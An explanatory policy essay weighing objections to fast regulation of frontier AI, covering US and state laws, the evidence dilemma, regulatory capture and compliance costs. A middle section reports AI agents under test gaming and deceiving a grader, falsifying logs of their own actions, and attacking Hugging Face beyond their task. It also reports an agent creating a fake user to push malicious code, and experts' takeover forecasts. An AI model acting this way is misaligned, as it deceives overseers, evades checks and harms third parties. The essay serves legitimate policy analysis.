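# Arguments against rapid regulation of frontier AI

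## What frontier AI regulation is, and how the dispute over its speed arose

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, orders and proposals that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* defines a frontier model as the most advanced model available at any given time, so a model can lose that status when a rival releases a better one. The best-known builders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

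Frontier AI regulation is a small part of AI law, with only a handful of laws on frontier developers. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape control.

How a company releases a model matters for almost every rule discussed below. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can monitor its use and change or withdraw it. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models, often loosely called open source, and their developers cannot recall the copies.

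The dispute is over rapid intervention, meaning binding government action on frontier AI before people have widely observed the harms it targets. Supporters think governments that wait for those harms could act too late. Critics think early rules will do damage of their own, possibly to prevent harms that would never occur.

### The kinds of rule

Disclosure duties require a developer to publish or report information but let the developer decide whether to release a model. Under California's SB 53, for example, the largest frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

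Three members of the House of Representatives published a draft of the SAFE AI Act in December 2026. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from the same week, would forbid releasing an advanced model without prior approval.

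Under liability rules, a developer needs no prior permission but has to pay if something goes wrong. The SAFE AI Act also includes a liability provision, which would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

A government can also ban a type of model or order a company to cut off access to one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are legal limits on what foreigners may receive, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models.

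Curl and Rozenshtein treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a basic question of design. The choice matters to the argument over speed because someone who thinks the danger is unproven can consistently oppose licensing but accept liability, which costs a developer much less if the harm never occurs. An objection to "regulation" in general may therefore apply to one of these tools but not another.

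### From the pause letter to the state laws

The dispute reached the wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none did. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that regulation was essential and suggested licences for the most capable models. This made the market leader one of the first prominent advocates of licensing, and critics have used that as an argument against the idea ever since. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

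The first real legislative fight was in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The AI Now Institute, a research group hostile to the big AI companies, regards those duties as a baseline of documentation and review for a narrow class of models. It notes that OpenAI was lobbying against the bill fifteen months after Altman's testimony. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom, with some hedging, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they were worried about California's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

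The European Union had meanwhile finished its AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. California returned to the issue in September 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, a similar law.

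### The December 2025 executive order

The federal government responded to the states on 11 December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order aimed at pre-empting state AI regulation. Members of Congress had already tried and failed to pass pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides or blocks state laws. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions criticism of those attempts from both parties and resistance from some governors. An early draft of the executive order had leaked on 20 November.

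In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also complained that state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. He based these arguments on the claim that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation".

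An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump went about it indirectly:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining federal money for broadband, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
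- The heads of two federal commissions were to look for ways to displace state rules under existing powers, one through a national disclosure standard and the other through the law against deceptive business practices.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. It had to spare laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure and on the states' own purchase and use of AI.

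The order's exceptions do not include frontier safety laws, which left SB 53 and the RAISE Act exposed. The one state law that Trump criticised by name, a Colorado statute against algorithmic discrimination, has little to do with frontier models. Curl and Rozenshtein describe its core as a duty of reasonable care for developers of high-risk decision systems. The order also gives no figures on what compliance costs a start-up. It is good evidence of the administration's view of state regulation in general, but much weaker evidence that rules on frontier models hurt small firms.

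The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 Trump presented his own legislative framework, whose subjects include child protection, free speech and innovation, according to the summary in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### June to December 2026

The same administration then began to intervene in frontier AI itself. It did so reluctantly at first. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the draft order, and PBS quoted him as unwilling to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nevertheless saw the order he signed in June as a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. The main events since then are these:

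- On 2 June Trump signed the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers to give the government early access to new models and rules out a mandatory licence.
- In the same week Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
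- Later in June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, then lifted both restrictions within weeks.
- Over the summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.
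- Also that summer, Illinois enacted a law that will oblige frontier developers to hire independent auditors.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill with a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described.
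- On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress.

The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

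Binding law now depends on the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats were already debating how to set up guardrails quickly. The SAFE and MONITOR proposals and a revised version of Trahan's bill appeared in early December. Hashim and colleagues observe that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power over dangerous models, and that none would pre-empt stronger state laws. Pre-emption had been the most prominent part of Trahan's draft six months earlier.

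Trump can still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* the day after the midterms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected a strong bill to pass in the first months of 2027 and thought Trump might well sign it. This was one journalist's guess on the morning after the election, and Hashim conceded that nothing is certain with Trump.

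### Who the critics are

People who object to fast regulation of frontier AI often want incompatible things.

Some people oppose most AI regulation. Their main political vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises the network's creed as the belief that AI means abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that a single federal law should pre-empt state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in technology start-ups, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. The Brockmans' gift seems at odds with the network's objection to entrenching incumbents, since OpenAI is one of the industry's clearest incumbents.

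A more moderate position accepts rules on how people use AI but rejects rules on the models themselves. This was British policy for several years. The government held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and it left the work to existing regulators in each sector (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). This approach is attractive because a bank's credit model and a hospital's diagnostic tool raise different problems, which the financial and medical regulators already understand. British ministers also acknowledged drawbacks, including inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates. The approach also does little about a danger that arises inside a laboratory, before anyone uses the model.

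Other critics accept that frontier models need rules but dispute the timing or the target. A British parliamentary committee took the "study first" view in 2016. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and a year later he signed SB 53. Ramzanali and Lenhart worry about haste, though they think laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary now. They describe Washington's recent measures as quick patches on decades of neglect, and they want Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection.

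Some critics want strong rules that the companies have not written. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, and that most safety work was voluntary and led by industry. Like Leading the Future, these critics suspect that incumbents bend rules to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that government should be tougher on the companies and give them less of a role in drafting the rules.

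Supporters of fast action also have commercial ties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a campaign network that wants binding rules on frontier laboratories now. By Gage's figures, groups in the Leading the Future camp spent $27.9 million on the 2026 elections, while safety groups and populist opponents of the AI industry together spent $44.4 million. Leading AI companies or their executives therefore fund both sides, and the source of a side's funding doesn't establish whether it is right.

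### The three objections

Three objections recur across these camps.

Regulation protects leading companies, because they can absorb compliance costs that would cripple a smaller rival and can afford to help write the rules.

Regulation burdens developers of open-weight models because it tends to be written as if developers control the finished model, and they give up that control when they release it.

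Lawmakers who regulate AI before harm appears have to rely on forecasts of what it will be able to do and what damage will follow, and either forecast may be wrong.

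## The case for acting quickly

All three objections are replies to one argument, which holds that governments may not get proof of serious danger from frontier AI until it is too late to act on it. The argument has four premises:

- AI improves faster than legislatures pass laws.
- Some of the possible harms are very large, and nobody could undo them.
- Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them.
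- A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so companies will not be cautious enough by themselves.

If all four are true, a government that waits for conclusive evidence of a harm may get that evidence only when the harm happens.

### How well the premises hold up

More than 100 experts wrote or advised on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. They report that by the end of 2025, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Congress has passed no binding law on frontier models in the more than three and a half years since the pause letter. The premise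 that AI moves faster than government is therefore true of legislation, but it is less true of government as a whole, which can act without a new law, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

The premise about irreversible harm is harder to test. Most safety regulation is based on past accidents. After a plane crash, investigators study what happened and regulators change the rules. Supporters of fast action think AI could cause harms that cannot be undone. Their main examples are biological weapons and loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much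 the difficulty of obtaining materials still limits novices. Nobody has yet observed either kind of catastrophe, so this premise is an extrapolation.

Once a model's weights are released, they cannot be fully recalled. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. Users can also remove the safeguards much more easily than they can with a model on a company's servers. As of late 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, so an ability that a company can monitor today may be available in a downloadable model next year. Whether that is dangerous depends on the ability, and people disagree about how much danger open release adds.

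Competition discourages some kinds of caution. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers at all. No laboratory heeded the pause letter. But twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that good practices spread because they attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to copy them. Anthropic recruits on its reputation for safety, so he has an interest in this view. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that voluntary measures work in the long run. Competition seems more likely to discourage expensive precautions, such as holding back a finished model, than inexpensive ones, such as publishing a policy.

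### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) set out the evidence dilemma, in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait for evidence that may come too late. Early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI abilities advance suddenly.

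Bengio and colleagues are more critical of early action in the second edition. They write that acting on limited evidence could lead to "ineffective or even harmful" policies, and that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work. Critics of fast regulation make the same point. Neither edition recommends a policy, so someone who cites the dilemma as a reason to regulate now is adding a judgement about whether acting too early or too late would be worse.

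Waiting may not reliably produce better evidence, which makes the dilemma more severe. Developers hold much of the relevant information, such as internal test results, and often keep it private. The tests have also become less trustworthy, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in how evaluators score them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) concludes that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive. This is a good argument for disclosure duties, which would produce some of the missing evidence, but a much weaker one for licensing or bans.

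In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but they think waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. They propose working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities those risks require. Deferring a risk works only if researchers can foresee the danger in time to prepare for it.

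Bengio describes two similar kinds of framework that companies and governments are developing. In one, new evidence of risk triggers specific safeguards. In the other, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The second kind puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may be unable to prove that a harmless model is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before Newsom signed SB 53, also discusses the dilemma.

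### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages the agents sent each other.

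OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

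Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group useful information.

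The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, as the agents looked for clues about how the grader worked. About 700 of them took part. Among the 533 that were active at the time and had already used the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat.

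Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic grader, not people. Still, people who monitor AI agents rely on records like these.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's live dataset service and gained administrator-level control of one group of machines. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

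OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, and realised that something was wrong almost a week after the victim, Hugging Face, had ended it. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

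The conditions were unusual, though. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability. An internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity; Redwood Research estimated that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI says the safeguards on its products would have detected the attack, but METR did not assess this. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident was not a loss of control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because people stopped the agents.

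OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of the investigation, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It needed the models because three people could not read all the material, so it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

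There is some evidence of similar behaviour elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. The agent then created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable.

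In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, giving a personal view, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about the next such group of agents. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

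That prediction assumes that AI abilities keep growing quickly while the agents' conduct and the companies' defences stay much as they were in July. The second assumption is doubtful, since OpenAI has announced tighter isolation and monitoring of its tests. The incident does show that a large group of agents can pursue an unauthorised goal together for days without their developer stopping them.

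### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI speeds up the building of its successors. A model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, which is better at the same work and so speeds up the one after that. If this happens, past progress becomes a poor guide to how much time is left.

People disagree about how fast the process could go largely because they disagree about how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a new generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The following generations take six months, then three, then six weeks, and the whole endless series fits into two years. But if six of the original twelve months go on work that AI cannot shorten, such as building data centres or waiting for long training runs, no generation can take less than six months, however capable the models become.

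Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He says this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that his company and others have described it publicly. He is well placed to know, but his company also benefits when people think its models are powerful. He mentions that critics have accused it of hype and of seeking regulatory capture.

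Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress would accelerate dramatically by 2030, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. They considered it equally plausible that progress would continue at its recent pace, or slow because of shortages of data or energy. The evidence since then is mixed. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, as METR had reported. Slowing revenue growth is a reason not to assume that faster research changes the economy at the same speed, but it doesn't refute METR's claim, because businesses can take years to make use of a new ability.

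Amodei's view of a slowdown has changed with the technology. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can study how it arises and how to prevent it. He believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

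If Amodei is right, the people who rejected the pause letter in 2023 were right about the timing, whatever their reasons. His argument also shows that acting earlier is not always better, since a delay is only useful when there is something to learn from it. But his argument is about slowing development, not regulation in general, and Amodei says he was already advocating regulation in 2023.

### The warnings of November 2026

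Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano said the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

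When Patel asked for a figure for the next year, Christiano said he thought the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year on the current path.

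These numbers are personal judgements, not the output of a model. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, Christiano must think that superintelligence arriving that soon would have at least a 30% chance of leading to a takeover. A critic can therefore reject his conclusion by expecting superintelligence later or by being more confident that developers could control it.

Christiano's case for acting before the danger is obvious also depends on the risk of theft. He thinks companies could not safely slow down later, because their security is so weak that an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He wants developers to stop improving their training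 algorithms until they fix this, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but thought current defences might not stop sophisticated attackers.

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he says he speaks as a private citizen. He admits that his view on halting algorithm work is not widely held.

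Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, hosted the Toronto lectures. Field reports that he said superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. The analogy illustrates his worry but is not evidence of when such a system will exist. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had told the interviewer Tom Reed in June that he expected superintelligence in about two to three years. Irving thought the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

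These are serious people, but they were not chosen to represent their field. The International AI Safety Report is better evidence of general opinion, although it is older. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reported that some experts considered a loss of control within several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. Both editions concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. Christiano is alarmed mainly by what has happened since, including the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

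### Why urgency does not settle the rule

Even if governments should act now, that does not settle what they should do. Many of the current proposals would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It happened during internal testing, so a licence to release a model, as in Schiff's MONITOR Act, would not have applied. Limits on open-weight models would have made no difference, since OpenAI had not released the weights. The SAFE AI Act's tests would not have helped by themselves, since the agents escaped during a test. The Act's on-site government evaluators, however, might have taken the early alerts more seriously. Security standards for test environments would have addressed the problem most directly.

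The premises also support different rules. Irreversibility is a stronger reason to check open-weight models before release than to check models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. If competition stops companies from being careful, a rule should bind all of them at once, but that does not determine how strict the rule should be.

The speed of AI progress also counts against some kinds of legislation. Bengio and colleagues cite rules that cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which makes such rules less reliable. A legislature that expects more surprises like this might prefer to give an agency broad powers, or to write duties that begin only when a model passes a specified test. However, an agency can also misuse broad powers quickly.

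Christiano and Amodei rely on much of the same evidence but disagree about the remedy. Christiano wants work on training algorithms to stop for now. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, and proposes slower progress under outside supervision.

The case for acting quickly also depends on when the people giving the warnings expect the danger to arrive. If the worst danger is six to twelve months away, a law that takes two years to pass and enforce will be too late, and companies and governments will have to rely on measures they can take under existing powers. If the danger is a decade away, legislators have time to study it first. A hurried new law makes most sense if the danger is a few years off, but the estimates of its timing are extrapolations.

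## The objection that regulation protects the leading companies

A law can impose the same duty on every AI developer and still leave the largest ones better off, because it hurts their rivals more. People who make this objection can agree that frontier AI is dangerous and that regulation is urgent, and still think the rules will give more of the market, and more political influence, to a few companies that are already hard to control.

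The objection is strongest against hurried rules. When a technology is new, the companies that build it understand it much better than legislators do, so legislators depend on them for advice. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes this argument about technology law in general, writing that early laws tend to entrench incumbents and suppress experiments, and that large technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would mostly rely on existing law, such as compensation for people whom a product injures. This approach adds no new paperwork, but compensation cannot undo an irreversible harm.

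### Fixed costs

The simplest version of the objection is about fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with firm size. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $2 million a year on audits and reports. The table shows the burden on firms of three sizes, with and without an exemption for firms with revenues under $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost with the exemption |
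|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | none |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the duty costs the smallest firm a thousand times more, as a share of revenue, than it costs the largest. If both firms make a profit of 10% of revenue, the cost equals all of the smallest firm's profit and a thousandth of the largest firm's.

The exemption gives the small firm a slight advantage instead. It doesn't help the mid-sized firm, which still pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm. A firm that grows past $500 million in revenue also suddenly owes $2 million, but that is only 0.4% of its revenue and is unlikely to stop a healthy company from growing. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers above the same revenue threshold, so this version of the objection applies much less to it than to a law without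 a threshold.

In the example, both firms also pay the same amount, but a company with twenty models may have to test all of them. The more closely the cost of a duty follows the size of the business, the less the duty favours large firms.

### Licences and rivals' costs

A licence can keep a newcomer out even if the application is cheap, because the newcomer has to wait for approval. If approval takes six months, a start-up that spends $10 million a month on staff and computers will have spent $60 million before its first sale. An established company also has to wait for approval of its next model, but it can keep selling its last one. Licensing also lets an official decide how many competitors there will be, which gives the existing companies a strong reason to lobby that official.

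A leading firm may even welcome a cost it must pay itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take a loss first. The rivals cut their output, the price rises, and the leading firm gains at once, even if nobody leaves the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

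Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Let *m* be the amount that a rule adds to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the price goes up by

*m* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ (*r* × (1 − *s*)))

where *s* is the dominant firm's share of the market, *d* measures how strongly customers respond to price and *r* how strongly the rivals' output does. The dominant firm gains if this price rise is larger than the amount the rule adds to its own average cost. For instance, suppose it has 60% of the market, *d* is 1 and *r* is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost then raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm comes out ahead if the rule costs it less than $4 a unit. If customers were four times as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only $1.50.

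The formula applies to costs that grow with output, such as the cost of a duty to screen every request that customers send to a model. A yearly audit doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps the leader only if it makes some rivals give up or never start.

Salop and Scheffman also allow that a rule can leave customers better off, even at a higher price, if it makes them want the product more. Safety rules might do this for AI, for example by making hospitals confident enough to use it.

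### Capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler published a broader theory. He argued that although regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, the industry usually acquires it, and it is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). An anniversary essay in ProMarket (2021) explains the reasoning. A regulator's decision might cost each consumer a few dollars, too little to justify an afternoon of study. The same decision may be worth millions to a company, so the company learns the details and lobbies. A handful of companies can also organise far more easily than millions of consumers.

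Companies can shape regulation in their favor without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists more ordinary routes, such as the industry's greater expertise, its influence over which questions get attention, and the movement of staff between companies and the agencies that oversee them. All of these are plausible in frontier AI, where few people outside the companies have worked on the largest models.

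Stigler's theory is weaker at explaining where regulation comes from. The *ProMarket* essay points out that industries often fight new rules, as they did during the New Deal and again in the 1970s. Once the rules exist, the same industries play a large part in how agencies apply them. According to a second *ProMarket* essay, Stigler "overclaims". A frontier AI company may therefore capture the agency that enforces a law it opposed, and a company's support for a law does not prove capture.

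The first essay's author saw this from inside the White House in 1971, when he sat on a committee that wanted more competition between railways and trucking companies. A federal commission regulated both industries. The truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the existing system, and Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had the plan stopped. As president a few years later, Ford asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months. Congress enacted the committee's whole agenda within five years, and transport prices fell. So an industry can defend a protective rule for a long time, but not necessarily for ever.

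Sincere campaigners can help an industry get such rules. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they sold alcohol illegally while the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In the analogy to AI, the Baptists are researchers who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers are companies that expect to profit from the rules.

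Yandle's idea explains how a bad rule can attract well-meaning supporters, but it does not show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. It is more useful for examining the details of a bill, because sincere supporters and self-interested ones want different provisions. A researcher who fears catastrophe wants tests that could stop a dangerous model, while a company that only wants protection from competitors would prefer expensive paperwork and tests its own models are sure to pass. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, between people who sincerely distrust government and companies that would rather not pay for safety.

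### Fifty sets of rules

Fixed costs add up if every state writes its own law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a paper on state AI laws that differences between states create uncertainty for developers, and that states with large markets can in effect set the rules for smaller ones. Its main example of a burdensome law is Colorado's. Dozens of local small businesses and start-ups complained about that law to the governor and legislature, but it has little to do with frontier models, so their complaints are only indirect evidence for the objection.

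The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws overlap. If five states each imposed a completely separate duty costing $2 million a year, a firm would pay $10 million a year, or half the revenue of the $20 million firm in the table. If four-fifths of the work for one state also satisfied the others, each additional state would add $400,000 a year, for a total of $3.6 million. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar, so they probably overlap a lot. That could change if more states legislate and their laws diverge.

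The Cato Institute's two complaints also partly offset each other. If companies design their products for California and sell them unchanged everywhere, they do not pay for fifty designs. This leaves the democratic objection that Californian legislators are making decisions for people in Nevada who cannot vote them out.

A single federal standard would end the duplication, but small firms would still pay the first $2 million. Pre-empting state laws without setting a federal standard would remove that cost too, but it would also remove any protection those laws provide.

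### The market version and the left-wing version

Start-up investors have made this objection most loudly. The Sun Journal reported their reaction to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned governments against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz thought that a duty to report to the government would make AI harder and more expensive to develop. Andrew Ng, a researcher who helped found Google's AI laboratory, said that lobbyists for the largest companies might win rules that hurt smaller ones. Ng added that talk of extinction gave governments an excuse to regulate, and regretted not opposing it more strongly.

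Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, gave a popular talk on regulatory capture the same year, arguing that regulation favors incumbents. All of these critics except Ng are best known as investors or heads of investment firms, and Ng also runs a venture fund. They would lose money if rules kept start-ups out, which is also why they notice burdens on start-ups that officials may miss.

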